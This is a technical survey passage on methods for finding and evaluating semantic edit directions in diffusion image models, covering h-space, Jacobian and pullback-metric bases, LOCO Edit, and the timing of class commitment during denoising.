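In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a set of shifts so that another network could tell from the images which shift had been applied. This criterion, which replaces variance, comes from a GAN method by Voynov and Babenko. The premise is that shifts are easiest to tell apart when each one changes something different.

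Each training step starts by generating an image from random noise with DDIM. The method then randomly picks one of K shifts and a strength s between −S and S, and generates a second image from the same noise. During the early part of sampling for this second image, it adds s times the chosen shift to the bottleneck activations, using Asyrp's sampling equation. A network called the reconstructor receives both images and predicts which shift was used and how strong it was. Training updates the shifts and the reconstructor together to reduce the prediction error, while the diffusion model's weights stay fixed.

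The shifts can satisfy this objective by ruining the image in K recognisably different ways. Zhang and colleagues first tried to prevent this by penalising pixel differences between the shifted and unshifted images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the shifts still turned every digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern. They then added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell shifted images from unshifted ones, and trained the shifts to fool it. They also initialised the final layer of each shift to zero, so the two images started out identical and diverged only during training.

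The loss depends on the finished image, so its gradient must pass back through every sampling step. Storing all the intermediate results for 20 steps took more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics cards used, even for small images of digits. To save memory, the method runs the sampler once and stores only the noisy images. It then recomputes each step, from last to first, and passes the gradient back through it. This requires an extra run of the sampler but keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of steps.

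A small network adapts the learned shifts to each face, as in Asyrp, so they are not quite fixed directions. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged a shift over 20 samples, and then over timesteps as well, the two edits they show looked almost the same as before, so a single vector was enough for at least those attributes.

They measured how often the reconstructor identified the correct shift and how often people found the shift interpretable. For the second measure, two people from a group of 16 with a background in computer vision marked each shift. Each person looked at eight examples of the shift, with nine strengths per example, and gave it a 1 if the change was smooth, consistent across the examples and easy to interpret, and a 0 otherwise.

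| Images | Number of shifts | Reconstructor accuracy | Average human mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

For celebrity faces, the reconstructor identified 93% of the shifts, compared with 0.4% for guessing, but people's marks averaged only 0.28, equivalent to about 70 of the 256 shifts. Part of the gap arises because a network can learn to recognise changes that people cannot name, and part because more shifts were requested than there are separate attributes. On digits, for instance, some shifts changed thickness and width together, although the method had also found separate shifts for each.

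The discriminator seems to have preserved image quality. Fréchet Inception Distance to real photographs rose only from 15.79 to 16.70 for celebrity faces, and it fell slightly for dogs. However, the study lacks a baseline. Zhang and colleagues left out random directions, arguing that these would take images outside the training data. But Kwon and colleagues had obtained realistic faces from random shifts of the same length as their smile shift, so a comparison at moderate strengths looks feasible. Without a comparison with random directions or PCA, it is hard to say how much the extra training adds.

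*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park and colleagues, 2023) finds directions for single images, then averages similar ones to get shared directions.

### Directions from labelled examples

Unsupervised methods leave someone to look at each direction and name it, which *SCALEX* identifies as the main obstacle to using them for large-scale studies of bias. Labels avoid this work by fixing the meaning in advance. Haas and colleagues take n images with an attribute and n without it, and average the differences between their latent representations q:

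v = (1/n) · Σ (q_i⁺ − q_i⁻)

They generate faces, then label them with a pretrained classifier for 40 attributes and a separate network that estimates head angle. For each attribute, they use the highest-scoring faces as positive examples and the lowest-scoring faces as negative ones. The resulting directions controlled smiling, glasses, age, sex and head rotation, and could be added together to change several attributes of one face.

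The formula also works in noise space, but it needs many more labelled examples there. With DDIM, a smile direction in h-space stabilised after a few examples, while one computed from x_T needed more than 200 to give a similar result. Random variation probably explains much of this difference. Averaging 200 differences between unrelated noise arrays of 196,608 numbers still leaves a random part with a length of about 44, which can easily hide a weak signal.

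When the images show unrelated people, the pairing in the formula has no effect. The direction is the difference between two group averages, so it includes anything else that distinguishes the groups. A second experiment avoided much of this problem by using real photographs of 100 people, each with a neutral face and several expressions. Haas and colleagues inverted the photographs with DDIM, recorded the bottleneck activations, and subtracted those for the neutral face from those for the most intense expression. Because both sets of activations came from the same people, differences in age and sex largely cancelled. The resulting directions transferred to generated faces.

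One way to test such a direction is to flip the sign of each paired difference at random before averaging. *SteerCheck* uses this as its strongest control because the examples and calculation stay the same while the label's consistent effect is removed. The paper also warns that the shuffled directions may still partly align with the original one.

### Removing one attribute's direction from another

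When two attributes correlate in the training data, a mean difference for one will usually change the other as well. Haas and colleagues correct for this by linear projection. To remove direction v₂ from direction v₁, they subtract the part of v₁ that lies along v₂:

v₁⊥₂ = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

Here ⟨v₁, v₂⟩ is the inner product and ‖v₂‖ is the length of v₂. The new direction is perpendicular to v₂. Several directions can be removed at once by placing them in the columns of a matrix V and computing [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ]v₁, where I is the identity matrix.

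They tested the correction on smiling, glasses, age, sex and hats. For each attribute, they edited 100 random faces with the original and the corrected direction, and repeated the test ten times with new faces. CLIP scored every attribute by comparing each image with a pair of descriptions, such as "An old person" and "A young person". The table gives the average change in each score, first for the original direction and then for the corrected one.

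| Edit applied | Smile | Glasses | Age | Sex | Hat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Sex | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
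| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

The original glasses direction changed the age score by 0.68 and the glasses score by only 0.32. After projection, it changed the age score by 0.13 and the glasses score by 0.38. Across the table, the average side effect fell from 0.36 to 0.12, while the average effect on the intended attribute fell only from 0.48 to 0.41. Projection also shortens the vector, but this probably doesn't fully explain the smaller side effects, because shortening alone would normally weaken the intended effect by a similar proportion.

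The columns may not be directly comparable, because CLIP's scores for different attributes are not necessarily on the same scale. The sex score changed by exactly 0.66 under four of the five original directions, possibly because it had reached a ceiling. If an edit already makes every face look male, a stronger edit cannot raise the score.

After the correction, the glasses edit's effect on the hat score rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses. This was the only one of the twenty side effects to grow, but the increase is well outside the spread of about 0.02 between repeats. If the correction removed the hat direction along with the others, as the matrix formula allows, then the edit vector was exactly perpendicular to the hat direction and still added hats, or at least something CLIP scores as hats.

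The two-number example shows how this can happen. If one group of faces has a glasses coordinate of 2 and another has −2, a correlation of 0.8 gives them average age coordinates of 1.6 and −1.6. The mean-difference direction for glasses is therefore (4, 3.2), and by the same reasoning the direction for age is (3.2, 4). Projecting the second out of the first leaves about (0.88, −0.70). This vector is perpendicular to the age direction, but it makes the person 0.8 units younger for every unit of glasses, while the original direction made them older by the same amount.

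To leave age unchanged, an edit must be perpendicular to the gradient of age, the direction in which age rises fastest. In the example this gradient is (0, 1), but the mean difference of (3.2, 4) points in a different direction because age and glasses are correlated. Haas and colleagues adapted their projection from a GAN method by Shen and colleagues, who used vectors perpendicular to a linear classifier's decision boundary. Such a vector is the gradient of the classifier's score, so moving perpendicular to it leaves the score unchanged. Moving perpendicular to a mean difference can still change the attribute.

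A real decoder is nonlinear, so the gradient of age varies across faces and timesteps. Many directions in h-space may also affect age, and after one is removed, the others can still change it.

Another option is to correct for the correlations directly. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) analyses two groups with Gaussian distributions and the same covariance. The direction that best separates them is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance. In the example, this multiplication turns the mean difference (4, 3.2) into (0.8, 0), which adds glasses without changing age. The paper's practical method trains a predictor on labelled activations and takes the directions to which its output is most sensitive.

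They compared this with a mean difference on one ImageNet class, the kuvasz, a large white dog, using the layer just before the bottleneck. A classifier recognised the breed in 30.5% of images made with the learned direction and 6.2% of those made with the mean difference. The mean difference also produced many dogs in the same pose. This comparison covers one class and uses a simple comparison method, but the difference is large. The choice of layer also mattered. On CIFAR-10, their method reached the target class 97.9% of the time at the layer before the bottleneck and 47.4% at the bottleneck. They suggest that the bottleneck's 4 by 4 grid is too coarse in this model, and that skip connections dilute an edit made there.

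Even a better direction depends on the available examples. In the celebrity photographs, 97% of the people labelled blond are women, so a direction for blond hair can easily change the person's apparent sex too. Wang and colleagues used the same face model as Haas and colleagues, and combined bottleneck directions for "male" and "blond" with a correction to the predicted image based on pixel statistics. This produced a blond man in 68.4% of images, compared with 46.7% for an earlier method that used classifier gradients. For men without blond hair, the pixel correction alone succeeded 98.4% of the time.

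## Directions for a single image: Jacobians and the pullback metric

PCA over many faces found no direction that closes the eyes, because so few portraits show closed eyes. A second unsupervised method in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* finds one from a single image. Haas and colleagues look for the small changes to that image's bottleneck activations that would change the denoiser's output most. How often a change occurs in the training data doesn't directly affect its rank, so a rare change can rank near the top.

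*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method at about the same time as Haas and colleagues. Both methods rank directions by the singular vectors of a Jacobian. Haas and colleagues differentiate the second half of the U-Net, from the bottleneck to the noise estimate, and edit the bottleneck at every timestep. Park, Kwon and colleagues differentiate the first half, from the noisy image to the bottleneck, and edit the noisy image at a single timestep.

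### From the bottleneck to the noise estimate

With the noisy image x_t held fixed, the Jacobian of Haas and colleagues is

J_t = ∂ε(x_t, h_t) / ∂h_t

The top right singular vectors of J_t are the perpendicular unit steps in h-space that change the noise estimate most. They also change the predicted image P_t most. For a fixed x_t, P_t depends on h_t only through ε, so the Jacobian of P_t is J_t multiplied by −√(1 − α_t) / √α_t. This factor scales all the singular values equally and leaves the order of the directions unchanged.

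For the celebrity-face model, J_t has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns. Storing its 6.4 billion entries would take about 26 gigabytes for each timestep, so the method uses power iteration, which finds the top singular vectors without building the matrix. It starts from a random vector v and computes J_t v, the rate at which the noise estimate changes as h_t moves along v. Automatic differentiation computes this as the derivative of ε(x_t, h_t + a·v) with respect to the number a. The method then holds the result fixed, takes its inner product with the noise estimate, and differentiates that product with respect to h_t. This gradient equals J_tᵀJ_t v. The method rescales it to length 1 and repeats the two steps.

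For the small Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying by JᵀJ turns the starting vector (1, 0) into (5, 4) and then into (41, 40), which is almost parallel to the top singular vector, (1, 1). This happens because each multiplication scales the part along (1, 1) by 9 and the part along (1, −1) by 1. Convergence is faster when the largest singular value is larger relative to the next one.

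To find several directions, the algorithm updates several vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again in every round, because otherwise they would all converge on the first direction. A slower version that uses less memory works in small batches and makes each new batch perpendicular to the directions already found.

These edits are much more local than those from PCA. Haas and colleagues found directions that open and close the eyes, move the mouth and raise the eyebrows. A direction computed at one timestep had a meaningful effect when they added it at every timestep, so three directions from each of 50 timesteps would give 150 candidate edits. The paper does not report how many of these had a clear meaning.

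A direction computed from one face also had a similar effect on other faces when added at the same strength. "Image-specific" therefore describes how the method finds a direction, and the direction may still be useful for other images.

An editor who wants to change one part of the picture can supply a mask that is 1 inside that region and 0 outside. The method multiplies the noise estimate by the mask and finds the top singular vectors of the Jacobian of the result. These directions change the region most, but they can also change the rest of the image, because the method does not penalise changes there. Suppose the two rows of the small Jacobian describe the mouth, (2, 1), and the rest of the face, (1, 2). The masked method gives the direction (2, 1). A unit step along it changes the mouth by 2.24, the most any unit step can, but also changes the rest of the face by 1.79.

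### From the noisy image to the bottleneck

Park and colleagues wanted to edit x_t itself, and for this they needed a way to tell which steps in noise space are meaningful. Ordinary distance is a poor guide there. Two copies of the same photograph with different noise can be far apart, even though they show the same thing. The researchers therefore measure a step by the change it causes at the bottleneck. If J = ∂h_t / ∂x_t is the Jacobian of the map from noisy image to bottleneck, the squared length of a small step v is

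‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

This is a pullback metric. Earlier work on VAEs and GANs built one by measuring changes in the output image, while Park and colleagues measure changes in h-space.

The unit steps that are longest under this metric are the leading right singular vectors of J, which the researchers call the local latent basis. Each vector v_i has a matching unit vector u_i in h-space, the direction in which the bottleneck activation moves when x_t moves along v_i.

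They keep the top 50 directions. Power iteration finds these in three to four minutes on one graphics card, or just three directions in about ten seconds. Their earlier paper, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, instead summed bottleneck activations from different positions, which made the Jacobian small enough to compute directly.

Editing a photograph takes five steps:

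1. Invert the photograph to its starting noise x_T with DDIM.
2. Denoise x_T as far as the chosen timestep t.
3. Compute the local basis at x_t.
4. Move x_t along one of the basis vectors.
5. Denoise the edited x_t the rest of the way to a finished image.

Simply adding a multiple of v to x_t in the fourth step sometimes produced noisy images, so Park and colleagues use a rule that they call x-space guidance:

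x_t(edited) = x_t + γ · [ε(x_t + v, t) − ε(x_t, t)]

The bracket is the change in the noise estimate when x_t moves by v, and γ sets the strength of the edit. This move is small, since v has length 1 and the starting noise of a 256 by 256 image has a length of about 443, so the bracket is close to the derivative of the noise estimate along v. Near T, this derivative is almost v, and the earlier paper approximates it as 0.99v. Guidance and plain addition should therefore give similar results near T and differ more at later steps. The published comparison fits this, with the larger difference at 0.6T. Park and colleagues write that they do not yet understand why guidance gives cleaner images.

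The edits changed age, sex, species, facial expression and texture, with coarser changes at T than at 0.6T. As a control, the researchers moved x_t along random directions, which badly distorted the image. When they first projected a random direction onto the space spanned by the local basis, it changed something recognisable, such as pose, without distorting the image. This comparison is close to the test that was missing for PCA in h-space. The result suggests that the 50-dimensional subspace matters more than the axes within it, although the evidence is a handful of example pictures.

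The earlier paper also tried PCA on the bottleneck activations of 1,000 images and got severe distortion, tangled attributes and many directions that mainly changed colour. Haas and colleagues got clean edits of pose and age from PCA in the same kind of space. The experiments used different samplers and may also have used different timesteps and edit strengths, so the failure is weak evidence against PCA in general.

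### Moving a direction to another image

Suppose someone looks through 50 basis vectors and finds one that makes straight hair curly. They want to use it on ten other photographs without repeating the search, but each photograph has its own local basis.

Park and colleagues transfer a direction v from one image to another through h-space. They convert v into its partner u, project u onto the span of the second image's top 50 h-space directions, restore its length, and convert the result back into a step in noise space. They call this parallel transport.

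Parallel transport carries a vector along a path, turning it as little as possible while keeping it tangent to the surface. On a curved surface, the result depends on the path. If two people carry north-pointing arrows from the equator to the North Pole along different meridians, the arrows point in different directions when they meet. Park and colleagues instead use a single projection, which involves no path, and justify this shortcut by assuming that h-space is flat.

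The projection finds the change closest to u that the second image's top directions can produce. This is a sensible way to adapt an edit, but it differs from parallel transport in the usual sense. If h-space were flat and every direction in it were available, parallel transport would leave u unchanged and there would be nothing to project. The projection has an effect only because the method keeps 50 directions per image and these differ between images.

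Converting back to noise space adds another approximation. The algorithm printed in the earlier paper reuses the projected vector's coordinates along the u directions as coordinates along the matching v directions, without correcting for the singular values. If two of those values are 3 and 1, a vector with equal parts of both directions becomes a step that moves the bottleneck three times as far in the first direction as in the second. The transferred edit therefore favours the directions to which the second image's activations respond most.

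Transfer worked well at T, where the top directions of different images are most alike, and less well at 0.6T. The earlier paper found shared directions in Stable Diffusion only among images made with the same prompt.

### What the metric takes for granted

The pullback metric depends on the assumption that ordinary straight-line distance is meaningful in h-space. Park and colleagues base this assumption on Kwon and colleagues' finding that edits there behave linearly. That finding concerns distances along one direction, but ranking directions requires comparing distances between them. It does not show that a unit step towards a smile is as large a change as a unit step towards a different background.

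The ranking also depends on the scale at which the network stores each activation. A second network could store one bottleneck channel at ten times the size and divide it by ten before the next layer. It would make exactly the same images as the first, but its pullback metric would be different. If the first row of the small Jacobian grows from (2, 1) to (20, 10), the top singular vector moves from (1, 1) to roughly (2, 1). The method of Haas and colleagues has a related weakness. It measures a step's effect on the output, where the scale is fixed, but it compares steps of equal length in h-space, where length depends on the scale of each channel.

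The pullback metric is also, strictly speaking, degenerate, because a Riemannian metric must give every nonzero step a positive length and this one does not. In the face model, J has at most 32,768 nonzero singular values, while noise space has 196,608 dimensions, so a step has zero length in at least 163,840 perpendicular directions. Two different noisy images can therefore be at distance zero from each other and still lead to different pictures, since x_t also affects the output through the skip connections and the sampling equation. This matters little for editing, which uses only the directions in which a step is longest, but it matters more for distances and shortest paths.

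The count of zero-length directions applies to the pixel model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* that Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has more numbers than the compressed noisy image. They use a pullback metric to blend a face with an artistic style. They assume that no direction has zero length near the points their method visits, which would make the pullback metric a true metric there.

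Moving x_t in most directions may barely change h_t. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the singular values of the map from x_t to h_t in a model of small photographs. At timesteps between 0.2 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, fewer than a tenth of the directions accounted for 98% of the sum of the squared singular values. Li and colleagues use only the top direction in their calculations, and found that adding more changed their results only marginally.

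### Where the edits fail

The singular vectors are perpendicular, but a single vector can change more than one attribute. Park and colleagues show an edit that adds a beard to a woman and also turns her into a man. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, an edit for long hair turns a man into a woman. The researchers blame the training data, in which few women have beards and few men have long hair. Computing directions from a single image does not avoid these correlations, because the denoiser has already learned them.

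In Stable Diffusion, some directions make the image change abruptly as the edit gets stronger. A Jacobian describes how the network responds to a very small step, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a larger one. Directions computed at timestep T caused drastic, unexpected changes in Stable Diffusion, although landscape photographs with no main object could be edited at any timestep.

Park and colleagues also computed local bases with a text prompt, which steers the directions towards the prompt. With the prompt "lion", the top three directions all made an animal more like a lion. These edits sometimes changed the subject's identity or the background, and they worked badly when the original and target shapes were too different, as when turning a giraffe into a tiger. The researchers suggest this happens because the directions come from what is already in x_t, which limits how far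 an edit can depart from the original.

### LOCO Edit: differentiating the predicted image

Chen and colleagues' method, LOCO Edit (low-rank controllable editing), avoids the bottleneck by using the Jacobian of the predicted image P_t with respect to the noisy image x_t. It therefore works with transformers as well as U-Nets, and because P_t is an image, an editor can mask it.

Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that, for an ideal denoiser, the Jacobian of P_t equals √α_t / (1 − α_t) times the covariance of the clean images that could have led to x_t, so the Jacobian's top singular vectors are the top principal components of those images. If the noise hides whether a mouth is open or closed, a direction that opens the mouth will rank highly.

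The method differentiates the predicted image rather than the noise estimate. The two rank directions identically in h-space, where x_t stays fixed, but can rank them in opposite orders when x_t itself moves. For example, with α_t = 0.5 and an ideal denoiser for Gaussian data, a unit step along a direction in which clean images have a variance of 4 changes the predicted image by 1.13 and the noise estimate by 0.28. Along a direction in which clean images do not vary, the same step changes the predicted image by 0 and the noise estimate by 1.41, because the denoiser treats the whole step as noise. Ranking by the noise estimate would therefore favor the direction that has no effect on the predicted image.

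Chen and colleagues measured the Jacobian of P_t in four models, including two transformers. Between timesteps 0.2 and 0.7, fewer than a tenth of the directions accounted for 98% of the squared stretching. They also compared the predicted image after a step with a linear approximation of it, and the two agreed closely at timestep 0.7 even for long steps. This second test is lenient because both quantities include the original predicted image, so they will agree whenever the step changes that image only a little.

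Their theory explains the low rank by assuming that images lie on a few mutually perpendicular, low-dimensional subspaces. The rank of an ideal denoiser's Jacobian then cannot exceed the total dimension of those subspaces at any noise level. The researchers acknowledge that real models depart from this theory, since their rank rises to nearly its maximum close to pure noise and close to the finished image.

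The method edits a photograph by inverting it to a timestep between 0.5 and 0.7, masking the region of interest, and choosing one of the top five singular vectors for that region. It then computes the top five singular vectors for everything outside the mask and subtracts the part of the chosen direction that lies along them. This step, called nullspace projection, reduces the side effects that remain after masking.

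In the mouth example, masking gave the direction (2, 1), and the rest of the face responds to steps along (1, 2). Removing the part of (2, 1) that lies along (1, 2) leaves (1.2, −0.6). To first order, a unit step in this new direction changes the mouth by 1.34, which is 40% less than a unit step along (2, 1), and leaves the rest of the face unchanged.

This projection is more reliable than the one Haas and colleagues applied to average differences between groups of images. It removes directions that actually change the outside region, whereas a difference between group averages may point elsewhere. But it removes only five of these directions, so weaker side effects can remain.

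Human raters judged whether each method changed the intended feature and preserved unrelated regions, both on the original image and after transfer to other images. The comparison included NoiseCLR, which learns directions by contrastive training, and BlendedDiffusion, which uses CLIP and a text description to edit a masked region. A lower LPIPS score means a smaller perceptual change to the image.

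| Method | Successful local edits | Successful transfers | LPIPS | Time to find a direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pullback metric | 32% | 14% | 0.16 | 8 seconds |
| Jacobian of the noise estimate with respect to x_t | 37% | 24% | 0.13 | 44 seconds |
| NoiseCLR | 32% | 66% | 0.14 | 1 day |
| Asyrp | 47% | 58% | 0.22 | 475 seconds |
| BlendedDiffusion | 55% | not possible | 0.03 | 120 seconds |
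| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% | 0.08 | 79 seconds |

Replacing the noise estimate with the predicted image and adding the steps that localise edits raised the success rate from 37% to 80%. The test favours LOCO Edit because its mask specifies the region to change, while the pullback method and Asyrp search for changes anywhere in the image. BlendedDiffusion also uses a mask, but it sometimes made no visible edit, which helps to explain its low LPIPS.

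LOCO Edit transfers a direction by adding the same vector to another noisy image, with no projection. When Chen and colleagues plotted their directions as images, those for eyes looked like eyes and those for lips looked like lips, so each direction is tied to a place in the picture. A transferred direction still worked when the new subject was in a moderately different position, but it did almost nothing to an image without the relevant feature. Some edits, such as adding glasses or curling someone's hair, were hard to find among the singular vectors and required a text prompt.

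Chen and colleagues rejected h-space partly because a unit step there changes the predicted image much less than a unit step in x_t does. This comparison depends on the scale of the activations, since a unit step may be small compared with the normal variation of h_t. Haas and colleagues got visible edits by taking larger steps and repeating them at every timestep.

### Other inputs, and directions without a Jacobian

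The same approach works for any input of the denoiser. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) differentiates the noise estimate with respect to the conditioning input, such as the visible part of a picture with a missing region. The top singular vectors of this Jacobian are the small changes to the conditioning input that most affect the estimate. A mask restricts the search to changes that most affect the missing region, so that the method can fill it in more varied ways.

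*GeoEdit* (2026) estimates local directions by sampling. It randomly perturbs a latent point by small amounts, runs each perturbed point through the model, and applies PCA to the differences between the resulting outputs and the original. The leading components approximate the directions in which realistic images can vary near that point. The method projects a desired edit onto these directions and takes a short step. Between steps, it adds a little noise and removes it again to keep the image realistic.

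Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, compute directions from the model's weights, without any image. A self-attention layer multiplies the features at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. These produce the queries and keys, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the values, which are the information it receives. The method adds the three together as

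C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

and takes the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions that the three matrices, taken together, stretch most. An edit adds one of them to the layer's input features between 0.8T and 0.5T.

The derivation starts from the change in the layer's output and removes everything that depends on the image by assuming that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance at early steps. It also replaces SᵀS with the identity matrix, where S holds the attention weights, and this approximation is hard to defend. The weights are never negative and those for each position add up to 1, so SᵀS can equal the identity only if each position draws on exactly one position and no two draw on the same one, which would mean that the layer rearranges the features without combining them.

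The experiments therefore support the method better than the derivation does. The method found directions for age, sex and expression in three seconds, while LOCO Edit took 79. In 105 edits, made from seven directions and 15 faces, it scored 0.82 for preserving identity, ahead of 0.78 for the pullback method and 0.70 for LOCO Edit.

The ranking of these methods also depends on the test. On SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the original image, Anand and colleagues reported 0.90 for the pullback method and 0.87 for LOCO Edit. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite order, with 0.60 for the pullback method and 0.71 for LOCO Edit. Weaker edits leave an image more similar to the original, so a different choice of attributes or edit strengths could easily reverse the order.

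## How semantic structure changes along the denoising trajectory

Park and colleagues got coarser edits at timestep T than at 0.6T. They also measured the spatial frequencies of the local basis to see how it changes as an image forms. Each basis vector in noise space has the same dimensions as an image, so it can vary mostly across broad patches (low frequencies) or in fine detail (high frequencies). The vectors at T contained a larger share of low frequencies, and the share of high frequencies grew as sampling went on.

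### How far apart two sets of directions are

Park and colleagues call the span of an image's top 50 h-space directions at a given timestep its tangent space. Comparing two tangent spaces vector by vector would be misleading, because the same directions might appear in a different order or as mixtures of one another. Principal angles avoid this problem. The first is the smallest angle between any unit vector in one space and any unit vector in the other. Each later angle comes from the same search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles:

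D = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₅₀²)

For example, suppose a floor has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a ramp has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.87, 0.5). Both planes contain (1, 0, 0), so the first angle is zero. The second is the slope of the ramp, 30 degrees or 0.52 radians, so D = 0.52. In practice, the angles are computed from the matrices U₁ and U₂, whose columns are the basis vectors of each space. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the angles (here 1 and 0.87). Any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the ramp would give the same result. Two 50-dimensional spaces at right angles in every direction would be 11.1 apart, the largest possible distance. The measure weights all 50 directions equally, so part of a distance may come from weak directions near the cut-off.

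The distance between tangent spaces, averaged over pairs of 15 images, was smallest at T and grew throughout sampling, which fits the finding that directions transferred less well at 0.6T. Transfer also rotated a direction more when the two tangent spaces were further apart, but this is largely because the method projects the direction onto the second space.

Park and colleagues then compared tangent spaces from different timesteps, using models with the same noise schedule and resolution. The spaces were more similar across timesteps in a model trained on celebrity faces than in one trained on ImageNet photographs. They attribute this to the face dataset being simpler, but the faces are also aligned, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. Either way, adding the same vector at every timestep is safer for portraits than for varied photographs.

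### How long the prompt matters

The researchers computed tangent spaces in Stable Diffusion using 50 random captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as prompts. Captions with similar CLIP embeddings gave similar tangent spaces, though this relationship weakened as sampling went on. The distances between tangent spaces for different captions stayed large until about 0.7T and then shrank, which suggests that the prompt has less influence on the local directions from then on.

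The result behind LOCO Edit suggests why the trajectory has the shape these measurements show. According to that result, the top directions of an ideal denoiser are those in which the clean images that could have led to x_t vary most. Near T, almost any training image could have led to x_t, so every x_t has nearly the same top directions. In photographs, these are broad patterns of light and dark. As the noise falls, each x_t has its own set of remaining candidates, which share a layout and differ mainly in detail, so the top directions differ more from one x_t to another. A prompt narrows the candidates more when x_t is mostly noise than when the picture is visible. In a face dataset, the candidates continue to vary in expression and hair, so the directions change less. This argument makes Park and colleagues' results unsurprising, but it doesn't establish their cause, because they measured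 the bottleneck of a trained network, which may not respond to the same things as an ideal denoiser's output.

### Two clusters and the moment of commitment

Other researchers have asked when a feature of the final image becomes fixed. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, worked out the simplest case, a dataset with only two equally common values, −1 and +1. The ideal prediction of the clean value is then

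P_t = tanh(√α_t · x_t / (1 − α_t))

Suppose x_t = 0.5. At α_t = 0.1, the prediction is 0.17, and the clean value has a 59% chance of being +1. At α_t = 0.8, the same x_t gives a prediction of 0.98 and a 99% chance that the clean value is +1.

With a sampler that adds fresh noise, x_t is moved by both random noise and a systematic drift. Early on, the drift pulls x_t towards zero, so the effects of random pushes fade. Raya and Ambrogioni showed that this changes when √α_t reaches about 0.64, or α_t = 0.41. The drift then pushes x_t away from zero, and a small random push can decide whether it ends at −1 or +1. Later, x_t is close to one of these values, and the drift corrects any pushes away from it. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the rules treat −1 and +1 alike but each run ends at one of them.

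DDIM, by contrast, follows the score at half strength, and repeating the calculation with that change shows that the drift never pulls towards zero. Any positive starting value ends at +1 and any negative one at −1, so the starting noise determines the outcome. "Undecided" can then only mean that adding fresh noise could still change the result.

The critical moment also depends on how it is defined. In this example, the drift stops pulling towards zero at α_t = 0.41, but the distribution of noisy values keeps a single peak until α_t = 0.5. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) likewise distinguishes the time when a trajectory commits to a class from the time when new modes appear. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) argues that a new peak typically appears beside the existing ones without a symmetric split,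 so such events are not symmetry breaking in general.

The class is decided much earlier in images because they have thousands of dimensions. Suppose that the averages of two classes differ from their midpoint by +0.1 and −0.1 in each of 10,000 pixels. At α_t = 0.01, this difference has shrunk to 0.01 per pixel, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.995, so no single pixel is enough to identify the class. Across all the pixels, however, each class average was originally 10 units from the midpoint and is still 1 unit away. The noise along the line joining the averages has a standard deviation of about 1, regardless of the number of pixels. The class is therefore just becoming detectable, although the image still looks like static.

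Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, turned this into a rule. They call the moment of commitment "speciation" and predict that it happens when α_t ≈ 1/Λ, where Λ is the variance of the training images along their first principal component (100 in the example). To test the rule, they trained U-Nets on five datasets with two classes each, such as pandas and seashores from ImageNet. They ran the sampler to a chosen timestep, copied the noisy image, and finished denoising the two copies with different random noise. They then used a classifier to check whether both copies ended in the same class.

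The probability of a match rose from one half to one as the copy was made later. The predicted α_t ranged from 0.33 for ImageNet at 16 by 16 pixels to 0.017 for the larger LSUN images, and the five curves looked very similar once time was rescaled by the prediction. This is strong evidence because Λ is calculated from the training images alone. However, the researchers deliberately chose pairs of very different classes, which favors a rule that assumes the first principal component separates them. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Achilli and colleagues have since removed this assumption. Their criterion compares the average evidence for one class over another with how much that evidence varies between samples, so it also covers classes with the same average.

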